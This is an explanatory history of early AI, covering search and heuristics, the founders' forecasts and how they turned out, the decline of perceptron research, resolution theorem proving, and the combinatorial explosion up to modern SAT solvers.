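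People working on logic problems differed somewhat from the Logic Theorist in that they tended to choose a rule because it would bring an expression closer to the goal. Newell and Simon therefore built means-ends analysis into GPS. Because records of people solving logic problems had helped to shape the program, its resemblance to people doing logic is weaker evidence of how they think than it looks, and a different kind of puzzle was a better test.

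In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. A person trying five a minute at random, without repeats, would need about 25 days on average, but many people solve it within ten minutes. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell reported that people find the digits in roughly the same order.

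The rightmost column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. Further steps of this kind give R = 7, A = 4, L = 8 and G = 1. That leaves N, B and O, which must be 6, 3 and 2 in some order. Simon and Newell inferred that people work one step at a time with a small short-term memory, and look for the column with the most information.

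The prediction about order was correct, but it's less clear what it confirmed. Simon and Newell themselves pointed out that most of the solution involves no trial and error. Under the stricter definition of search, which requires rejected alternatives, a person who works this way is barely searching. The order also follows largely from the arithmetic, so very different kinds of solver could produce it. Simon and Newell accepted that the records showed a great deal about the task but little about the system doing it, which "might be almost anything" within a few broad limits.

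Chess gave clearer evidence that people search, but also showed that they search differently from efficient programs. De Groot's players followed one line of moves, returned to the starting position and then followed another. A program called MATER instead kept a list of all the positions it had reached and continued from the most promising. This seemed considerably more efficient, but people can't hold that many positions in memory.

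By 1970 Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail on only three kinds of task: chess, logic and letter arithmetic. They now considered means-ends analysis a special case of a more general ability to extract information from a problem. They also could not explain how people arrive at a problem space, their representation of the problem. Suppose someone wants to know the smallest number of matches needed for a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. Searching through all possible pairings is hopeless, but each match eliminates one player and 108 have to go, so the answer is always 108. Simon and Newell described their ideas about how people find such representations as "fragmentary and conjectural".

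### The forecasts

The best-known forecasts date from the start of this work. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text, published as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, was a joint product, and a note to it quotes Genesis on Jacob's voice and Esau's hands. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts. Simon predicted that within ten years:

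- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

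The blog's extract cuts off the last prediction after "qualitative statements". That shortened version would almost certainly have come true, since many psychological theories already consisted of qualitative statements.

Simon went on to claim that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted, without giving a date, that their abilities would grow until, in a "visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

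Writers often quote Simon as forecasting in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Simon was distinguishing what machines could technically do from what it would pay to have them do. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. His technical claim is still very strong, but he was not predicting that people would have no work left.

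In a 1967 book on the theory of computation, Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1961 he had said, more cautiously, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky making a more extreme forecast, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, but the quotation is probably not genuine. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

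### Why human range seemed near

Nobody appears to have set out the full reasoning behind these forecasts, but the talks and papers suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Hard intellectual tasks are searches through problem spaces.
2. Heuristics developed for one task carry over to others.
3. Computers will keep getting faster and larger.
4. Machines will therefore soon handle about the range of problems that people handle.

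Simon based the claim about search on a handful of programs, and he warned his audience that there were still very few. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned programs that told the letter O from the letter A, designed small electric motors, played checkers and composed music. He thought the same approach would work on problems he called ill-structured, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging the quality of a school system. The goals of such problems are vague, but generate and test needs a way to check each candidate solution, and in nearly all his examples the programmer could state that test exactly. The programs therefore showed that a computer could work with symbols as well as numbers, but left open whether it could work without a clear definition of success.

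The evidence that heuristics carry over from one task to another came mainly from GPS, and it was mixed. The same comparison of state and goal worked on logic, puzzles and simple integrals. But the search stayed short mostly because of the list of operators and differences, and a person had to write a new list for every task. The program's range could therefore grow only as fast as people could analyse new subjects. SAINT was much better than GPS at integrals because Slagle had built more knowledge of integration into it.

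The Logic Theorist's results suggested that the faster computers then on the way might help little. The program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory. When Newell and colleagues gave it only the axioms and one useful theorem, the proof took three steps and fifteen minutes, and with the axioms alone it found no proof.

The two extra steps multiplied the time by 90, or by about 9.5 per step. If that rate continued, a five-step proof would take almost a day and a nine-step proof over 20 years. Two runs are too few to establish a rate, especially because the program had different theorems available each time. Still, Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 smartphone, is 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. If each step multiplied the time by 9.5, a speed-up of that size would add fewer than seven steps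 to a proof.

Success on small problems did not show how much longer large ones would take. If one heuristic leaves an average of 2 moves to consider at each step and another leaves 1.1, a five-step problem has 32 paths with the first and about 2 with the second. A computer that examines 1,000 paths per second finishes almost at once with either, so a researcher could reasonably report that both work. On a 50-step problem, the second heuristic leads to about 117 paths, which take a fraction of a second to examine, while the first leads to about 10^15, which take about 36,000 years. Researchers could tell such heuristics apart only by testing them on longer problems, and the early machines had too little memory for many of those.

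The founders had a good reply to this. Simon and Newell estimated from their records that a person considers only about ten states of a problem per minute, so someone who solves a problem in half an hour has considered about 300. If people solve hard problems by search, they must use heuristics that keep the search very small, whatever the size of the problem space. A computer with the same heuristics would not need to be very fast. Minsky took a similar view of hardware in 1961, when he said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it.

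If thinking is search, this is a reason to believe that good heuristics exist, but not that programmers would soon be able to write them down. People who think aloud report the moves they consider, but seldom why those moves came to mind and thousands of others did not. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the early 1960s of his MIT group's aims, Minsky wrote that the field was limited only by the amount of qualified effort and by the machines available.

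Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argue in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that people are fairly good at predicting how long a project will take if it only needs work, and bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. The early forecasts make sense if finding heuristics mostly took work. But Simon and Newell admitted that they could not explain where problem spaces come from, which suggests that an idea was missing.

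### How the predictions turned out

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue depended far more on fast calculation than on the selective, humanlike search that Simon had in mind.

It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because that depends on what counts as important and on whether the computer must also come up with the theorem itself. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though a person had posed it. AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026, nearly 60 years after the deadline, and by then they relied heavily on learned representations.

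Simon already had some support for the music prediction in 1957. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed pieces by generating notes at random and rejecting those that broke rules such as those of counterpoint, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. This was weaker praise than the "considerable aesthetic value" that the prediction required. David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which recombined patterns from existing scores, came closer to meeting that standard. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took one of its pieces for genuine Bach. Critics disagreed about the program's music, so the prediction came true in the 1990s at the earliest, and only on a generous reading.

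The psychology prediction failed as stated, because most psychological theories never took the form of programs. It came close in research on problem solving, which Newell and Simon's approach dominated for more than three decades, according to *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012). The approach lost that position in the early 1990s, and psychologists abandoned its method of inferring strategies from think-aloud records. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) still regarded means-ends problem solving as a general description of human cognition. But he argued that the framework needed a measure of how strongly a person has learned each rule, to explain why people's behaviour varies and why they improve with practice.

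The broader forecasts failed too. Machines could not do all human work in 1980 or 1985. If a generation is about 30 years, Minsky's deadline was around 1997, when computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation.

### How typical the optimism was

Several leading figures shared Simon and Minsky's expectations. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by about 1978. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But Muehlhauser also found that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when such machines would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish one.

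Some prominent people had doubts. In a 1961 discussion, Shannon suggested that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, easily described job. Minsky bet at the same discussion that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Shannon wrote that he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

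The best evidence about the wider field is a survey that the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Most were far less optimistic than Simon had been in 1960. Their answers may not reflect what they would have said in 1960, because by 1972 they had seen the ten-year predictions fail.

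Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reported that experts and non-experts gave very similar answers, and that both favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison between the groups rested on a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

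Combining the two groups avoids having to decide who counted as an expert. In the published figures, 34 of the 95 predictions, just over a third, fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Simon's twenty years falls inside this noticeable cluster, but most of the predictions do not. The collection also provides little evidence about the founders' generation. Armstrong and Sotala recorded a group of expert opinions as one prediction, at the median expert's date, so a survey like Michie's counts the same as one person's forecast. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted from a similar collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists.

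## Why learning machines lost ground, 1955 to 1970

In the 1950s, several groups were building machines that learned from examples, much as Turing had proposed with his unorganised machines. This was an alternative to writing search programs. By 1970 most of those groups had moved to other work, and search was the core of AI. This was partly because nobody could train a learning machine to do anything very hard, but funding, access to computers and the way universities divided the subject also mattered.

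### Learning as an aid to search

Minsky had written his 1954 doctoral dissertation on neural networks, and he gave learning a long section in his 1961 survey, but he presented it as one of several ways to cut down a search. Pattern recognition lets a program classify a problem and try only the methods that suit it. Learning steers the search towards whatever worked on similar problems before. Planning replaces the search with a much smaller one, and Minsky expected the largest gains from it. A twenty-step search with ten choices at each step has 10^20 paths. If a plan supplies four evenly spaced intermediate goals, the program needs only five four-step searches, with 50,000 paths in total.

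Minsky was unenthusiastic about learning by gradual adjustment. Such a system changes its tendencies slightly after each success or failure, so in effect it averages over many trials. He thought an intelligent learner would more often draw a definite conclusion from a single experience, such as that a hypothesis was wrong. He expected gradual methods to survive as components of larger programs, but "mainly by default".

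### Why small steps can fail

Minsky's technical argument was about hill-climbing. He liked that the work grows only in proportion to the number of settings. A machine with 2,000 settings needs about 2,000 trial changes to find the best direction for each step, twice as many as a machine with 1,000.

The usual objection to hill-climbing was that it can get stuck on a minor peak. Minsky was more concerned that on hard problems most small changes have no effect, which he called the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. Simon's ten-dial safe, if it has no defect, is an extreme case, because the door stays shut whether nine dials are right or none. Small changes then give no information, and changes large enough to have an effect are little better than guesses.

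R. M. Friedberg had run into this in experiments published in 1958 and 1959. His system generated random programs of 64 instructions for a simple simulated computer and tested them on small tasks, such as deciding whether two bits were both 1. When a program succeeded, the system made each of its instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. The system learned some very easy tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. After several changes to the method, it was still a little worse than chance. Minsky thought the changes had helped only by making the steps larger, which brought the method closer to guessing.

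Minsky put much of the blame on the way the system assigned credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the success of a whole program is poor evidence about any one of them. He called this the credit-assignment problem. If a machine wins a game of chess after making a million decisions, it could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but this works only if the decisions are largely independent, and in chess they are not.

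These were fair objections to the machines of 1961. But the argument about hill-climbing depended on treating the machine as a black box, which ruled out using calculus to find the slope. The designer of a neural network knows exactly how its output depends on its settings. If each unit's output varies smoothly, instead of jumping between off and on, a program can calculate the slope for every setting at once, with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. This method, backpropagation, became widely known only in 1986.

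### Samuel's checkers program

The best answer to the credit problem at the time came from Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which also used search. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features such as mobility, advancement and control of the centre. Samuel supplied the features, and the program adjusted the weights.

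At every move, the program compared the score that its function gave the current position directly with the score that came back from searching ahead. The result of a game would have given it only one piece of information about dozens of decisions. Suppose the function rates a position at +3, but the search shows that the opponent can hold the program to +1. The function's score was 2 points too high, so the program shifts the weights against the features that had favoured the position. The search thus trains the function, and a better function makes the next search more reliable without making it longer. The program changed its weights quickly at first and more gradually as it gained experience, which prevented wild swings early on.

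Minsky called Arthur Samuel's checkers program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that "matches average human ability". Its reputation rose in 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a checkers master. Nealey won a return match the following year. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world title. It probably played at the level of a decent amateur, well below that of a master.

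Few people followed Samuel's example. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) suggested a practical reason. Anyone who built a learning program had to choose the range of programs it could turn into, and then invent a method for moving among them. Friedberg's range was so wide that learning was hopeless, while a very narrow range would contain nothing worth learning. Research on learning therefore meant "doing a double task and taking a double risk", and the programs were too different from each other for the results to accumulate.

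### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The perceptron, the best-known learning machine of the period, did no search at run time. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed it to recognise patterns. The simplest version has a "retina" of light sensors, a middle layer of units that each receive signals from some of the sensors, and an output unit. The connections between the sensors and the middle layer are random and fixed, and only the connections to the output unit have adjustable weights. The output unit adds up the weights of the active connections and outputs yes if the total is above zero.

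After each example, a trainer gives the machine the right answer. If the machine was correct, nothing changes. If it wrongly answered no, it adds 1 to the weight of every active connection, and if it wrongly answered yes, it subtracts 1 from each. In the table, a very small machine learns to answer yes when at least one of two inputs is on. It has one weight for each input and a third for a connection that is always active. All three start at 0.

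| Inputs | Right answer | Total | Machine's answer | Weights after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, on | yes | 0 | no | 0, 1, 1 |
| off, off | no | 1 | yes | 0, 1, 0 |
| on, off | yes | 0 | no | 1, 1, 1 |
| off, off | no | 1 | yes | 1, 1, 0 |

With the final weights, the machine answers all four possible inputs correctly. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections, without anyone having to write down a rule for the task.

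In July 1958 Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, showed the press a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704. It had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and make copies of itself, and even to "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran's 1991 thesis) points out that the task suited the machine well, because the perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if they appeared in random positions.

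### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can compute. Teachers usually explain its main result with exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let a and b be the weights of the two inputs and c the weight of the connection that is always active. The small machine in the table would need:

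- c ≤ 0, to answer no when both inputs are off;
- a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, to answer yes when only one is on;
- a + b + c ≤ 0, to answer no when both are on.

Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two for "no" gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so training cannot find weights that work.

A perceptron with a middle layer can compute XOR if one middle unit is connected to both inputs. But Minsky and Papert proved a limit that applies to these perceptrons too. Their theorem concerns parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd. With two sensors, parity is the same as XOR. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one middle unit is connected to every sensor on the retina, however many middle units there are.

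The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on k, the number of active sensors. If some set of weights works, then averaging it over all rearrangements of the sensors gives another set that works, and with these weights the output unit's total depends only on k. If no middle unit is connected to more than m sensors, this total is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. The total must be above zero when k is odd and at or below zero when k is even, so on a retina with n sensors it has to switch n times as k goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most m can switch at most m times, so m must be at least n.

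Rosenblatt's Mark I machine would have needed a unit connected to all 400 of its sensors to compute parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even. The design was meant to pool evidence from many units that each covered a small part of the picture, and such evidence is worthless for parity. Minsky and Papert found a similar limit for judging whether a figure is in one piece. An ordinary serial program can compute parity easily by checking the sensors one at a time and recording whether the count so far is odd or even.

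None of this rules out a network whose middle layer can also learn, which could develop whatever units a task needs. But such a network raises the credit-assignment problem again, because when the output is wrong, it is unclear which middle units should change. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, notes that nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, but this was only their intuition.

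### How much damage the book did

Many people took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. The course chapter calls this "the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI". Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those". In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert tells the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, so that her jealous sister can have the Defense Department's research money to herself.

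*Perceptrons* was published in 1969, too late to have caused the crisis in neural network research, which Olazaran found was already under way by 1965 or 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had switched to adaptive signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group ran out of money for its learning machine, Minos, in 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by symbolic programs. Of the three main groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when the book came out, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Many of the book's arguments had circulated for years before it was published, so they may have contributed to the crisis.

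Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to treat the proofs in *Perceptrons* as a verdict on the whole approach because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a discipline and this verdict helped to legitimise it. In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that the book dealt with a machine no enthusiast would call typical, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Block was right, but he had no multilayer system that performed well enough to prove it.

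In his thesis, though, Olazaran assumes from the start that technical superiority results from settling a scientific controversy, so superiority cannot explain how the controversy was settled. That excludes the simplest explanation, that perceptrons lost partly because they did not work very well. His own interviews offer some support for this explanation. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told him that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

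### How the field divided

Newell traced the split between AI and pattern recognition to several choices that tended to go together. Pattern recognition grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and became a separate field.

| | AI | Pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Described intelligence with | symbols and programs | continuous quantities |
| Typical task | solving problems | recognising patterns |
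| Main interest | performance | learning |
| Took ideas from | psychology | the physiology of the brain |
| Order of operations | mostly one at a time | many at once |
| University department | computer science | electrical engineering |

Researchers could combine views from both camps. Samuel's program, for example, played a game and also learned, and in the early 1960s people with every mixture of these views attended the same conferences. By about 1965 the two camps had separated, although Newell thought that by almost any account they should have been a single field. He warned readers that he was a partisan in some of these disputes and that his dates were highly approximate.

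Editors and conference organisers reinforced the division. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, because they judged progress there "barely discernible". According to Newell, the field decided at the 1971 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London that later meetings would not accept papers purely on pattern recognition. The sociologist James Fleck, cited by Olazaran, dates the decision to the 1973 conference. On either date, the decision formalised a split that had happened well before.

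AI researchers kept working on vision. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts published work on a program that interpreted pictures of solid objects with flat faces. It divided the scene into parts, used a built-in model of the possible shapes and produced a symbolic description. Newell saw this as the moment when AI took recognition back from the other camp. But AI now treated recognition as a form of problem solving, with representations that a programmer had written, and research on learning remained in electrical engineering.

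### Money and computers

The armed forces paid for both kinds of research. According to Communications of the ACM, the Navy supported Rosenblatt, and both the Navy and the Air Force funded Minsky's early work. The balance changed after 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how ARPA concentrated its AI money on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and later SRI. Fleck estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of all AI funding in the United States for the ten years from 1964.

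Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or about $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. Marvin Denicoff, another Navy official, told Olazaran that his office had funds at the level of $40,000 or $50,000. On those figures, AI at MIT received 15 to 19 times as much as a Navy project. Rosenblatt may have had more than Denicoff's figures suggest for a while, since a Cornell colleague remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. But he never got money from ARPA, and in his last years he had very little funding from any source.

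ARPA's computing office paid for some work on pattern recognition, so it had not ruled out learning machines. But it chose a few laboratories and largely let them decide what to study, and the people who ran those laboratories believed in symbolic programs. ARPA's money also bought computer time, whereas the SRI group had no computer for simulating its networks until 1964. Minsky and Papert wanted to influence where money went. Papert said they wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought funding and effort were being wasted on misguided applications of neural networks.

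### Whether search was the better bet

More money would not have bought Rosenblatt anything like a modern image-recognition system. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the network that led most computer vision researchers to switch to learned representations. They ran 1.2 million photographs through it about 90 times, or 108 million passes. Each pass takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, and computing the corrections to the network takes about twice as much arithmetic as the pass itself. The total is roughly 4.5 × 10^17 operations. An IBM 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions per second, so the training would have taken it at least 1.2 million years. The actual time would have been longer, because the 704 multiplied more slowly than it added.

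Special hardware might have been faster but would have been very expensive, as a computer engineer noted in a comment on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Early computers kept costs down by reusing one small arithmetic circuit, whereas a network built in hardware needs a great many circuits and connections at once.

But AlexNet is a misleading standard, because much smaller networks can be useful. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network with 64,660 connections to read handwritten digits from the US mail. They ran 7,291 images through it 23 times. By the same method of counting, that took about 6.5 × 10^10 operations, which would have taken two months on an IBM 704. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could do over a million operations per second and might have finished within a day. So hardware explains why nobody in the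 1960s trained a network to recognise photographs of everyday objects, but nobody trained one to read digits as well as LeCun's did because researchers lacked large collections of digitised examples and an effective way to train several layers.

Search programs were also short of computing power. In the progress report that set out Minsky and McCarthy's aims for their group, Slagle wrote that two of his integrals had taken about 13 minutes each on an IBM 7090, and that he had spent much of the past year squeezing his program, SAINT, into memory. Still, SAINT could pass a calculus examination, and no learning machine of the time could do anything comparable, so someone choosing between the two approaches in 1961 had good reason to prefer search.

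It is harder to justify how little work on learning remained by 1970. The case against multilayer networks rested on an intuition that almost nobody was testing, and a grant of $50,000 a year would have been less than 7% of what Project MAC spent on AI. A few such grants might have led to backpropagation sooner, or achieved nothing. Widrow had students, funding and a working machine in the early 1960s, but never found a way to train more than one layer.

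## The combinatorial explosion and the turn to hand-written knowledge, 1965 to 1990

While search was displacing learning machines, researchers were finding that search programs that worked on small problems became impractically slow on larger ones. They disagreed about whether the programs needed better search methods or more knowledge of the subject. The slowdown was easiest to see in theorem proving, which had a method that was guaranteed to work.

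### Resolution and its unwanted clauses

In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, a single inference rule that is enough for all of first-order logic. In *The Birth of Prolog*, Bembenek (2016) explains that Robinson blamed the combinatorial problems of earlier provers on the simple rules they used. Logicians had kept those rules simple so that people could follow each step, but a computer can take larger steps.

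A resolution program works with clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, the program can merge the two clauses and drop that pair. For example, it gets "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p, or r". To prove a theorem, it adds the theorem's denial to the statements it was given and keeps merging until it reaches an empty clause, which is a contradiction.

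Suppose a program knows that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carl's parent and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It can prove that Ann is Carl's grandparent like this:

| | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is not y's parent, or y is not z's parent, or x is z's grandparent | rule |
| 2 | Ann is Bob's parent | fact |
| 3 | Bob is Carl's parent | fact |
| 4 | Ann is not Carl's grandparent | denial of the theorem |
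| 5 | Ann is not y's parent, or y is not Carl's parent | 1 and 4, with x = Ann and z = Carl |
| 6 | Bob is not Carl's parent | 2 and 5, with y = Bob |
| 7 | (empty) | 3 and 6 |

The program finds the values of x, y and z by matching statements, so it never has to try every person in every position. Robinson proved that if the clauses contain a contradiction, resolution will eventually reach it. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, used a resolution prover to answer questions by drawing conclusions from facts written in logic. To find Carl's grandparent, such a program can add the statement that nobody is Carl's grandparent, and the value of x that produces a contradiction is the answer.

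A program that merges clauses indiscriminately produces far more of them than it needs. The four starting clauses above can merge in five ways, three of which help with the proof. If the program had 1,000 facts about who is whose parent, there would be 2,001 ways, and still only three would help. The new clauses can then merge with the old ones and with each other. If one pair in ten yields something new, 100 clauses produce about 500 more in the first round, 17,000 in the second and 16 million in the third. Some rules can produce endless new clauses without any facts. "If x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z" can merge with a copy of itself to give a rule about four people, then five, and so on.

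One remedy, the set-of-support strategy, allows only merges that involve the denial of the theorem or something derived from it. In the example, this leaves only one possible first step. Newell and Simon described the strategy as a form of working backwards, which the Logic Theorist had done from the start. They recalled that theorem-proving researchers had resisted heuristics that might miss a proof, and seriously considered them only after their programs had repeatedly failed because of the combinatorial explosion.

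### Two critics from outside

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the difficulties came from a false picture of how people think. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. His report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) traced the field's confidence to a few early successes and to the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity.

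Dreyfus argued that people do not solve problems by counting out alternatives. One of his examples was a chess player who noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended, and only then began working through moves. Dreyfus called the marginal awareness that drew the player to that part of the board "fringe consciousness". He held that programs lacked it, and that they also lacked people's ability to tell the essential from the incidental and to cope with ambiguity without first removing it. He divided intelligent activity into four types and concluded that only two could be programmed, because the others needed these abilities. He thought progress on the others would have to wait for computers of an entirely different kind, of which the human brain was the only example.

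Papert (1968) answered at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of repeatedly concluding that no algorithm could work because Dreyfus could not imagine how one would. He also mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong.

Dreyfus was right about chess players, as de Groot's finding that masters considered only a few dozen positions had already suggested. But a player who sees a weakness at once has still processed information somehow, and Dreyfus's example doesn't show that a digital computer couldn't do the same. Neural networks, which run on digital chips, later succeeded at recognising pictures. This is evidence against his conclusion, though the networks work very differently from the programs he was criticising, which is a point in his favour.

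The other critic, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, had more influence over funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to review the field and published his report in 1973. He blamed the field's disappointments partly on a failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion. A program could look impressive with a small store of knowledge, but the number of ways to combine the items grew explosively as the store got larger. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work on general-purpose intelligence that was supposed to connect them. Support for AI in Britain then shrank to a few universities.

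McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also complained that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether or not it was useful to industry or resembled the brain. Still, he conceded that AI had been only moderately successful. He was right that researchers had recognised the explosion early, since Shannon had designed his chess programs around it in 1950. But they had still not overcome it twenty years later, and some of the field's leaders had already told their sponsors much the same as Lighthill.

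### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Lighthill's diagnosis was informal, but computer scientists already had a more exact way to discuss hard searches, which Stephen Cook introduced in 1971 and Richard Karp extended in 1972. Both studied problems in a class called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. These problems suit generate and test, because testing each candidate is fast even if there are exponentially many.

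Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be true. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Karp listed 21 of them, including problems about scheduling jobs, packing a knapsack and finding a route that visits every point of a network once.

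Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. If they are right, any exact method will be slow on some inputs, so no heuristic can make every search short. Researchers had to give up hope of finding one general way to avoid the combinatorial explosion, at least for exact solutions.

But NP-completeness concerns worst cases and doesn't show how often they occur. Exponential growth also doesn't have to be steep. If the work doubles with each new variable, 1,000 variables multiply it by about 10^301, but if it grows by 1% with each variable, they multiply it by only about 21,000. NP-completeness also doesn't show that machines will fall short of people, because nothing suggests that people can solve the worst cases either. Someone packing a suitcase either has an easy problem or settles for a fairly good arrangement.

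Modern satisfiability solvers are strong evidence that a problem's worst case can be a poor guide to its difficulty in practice. They routinely handle formulas from chip design and software checking that have millions of variables. They search using conflict-driven clause learning, a technique João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996.

Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a, or not b, or c" and "not a, or not b, or not c". A solver guesses that a is true, guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, and then guesses that b is true. The clauses now require c to be both true and false. A simple program would change b and continue, but it might repeat the same mistake for each of the 2^20 (about a million) settings of the unrelated variables. A modern solver uses resolution to merge the two clauses into "not a, or not b" and saves the result. It then jumps back to the guess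 about a and sets b to false, and the saved clause prevents it from making both true again.

Newell and Simon had seen the need for something like this in 1975, when they pointed out that programs used information found at one point in a search only at that point, and so had to rediscover the same facts repeatedly.

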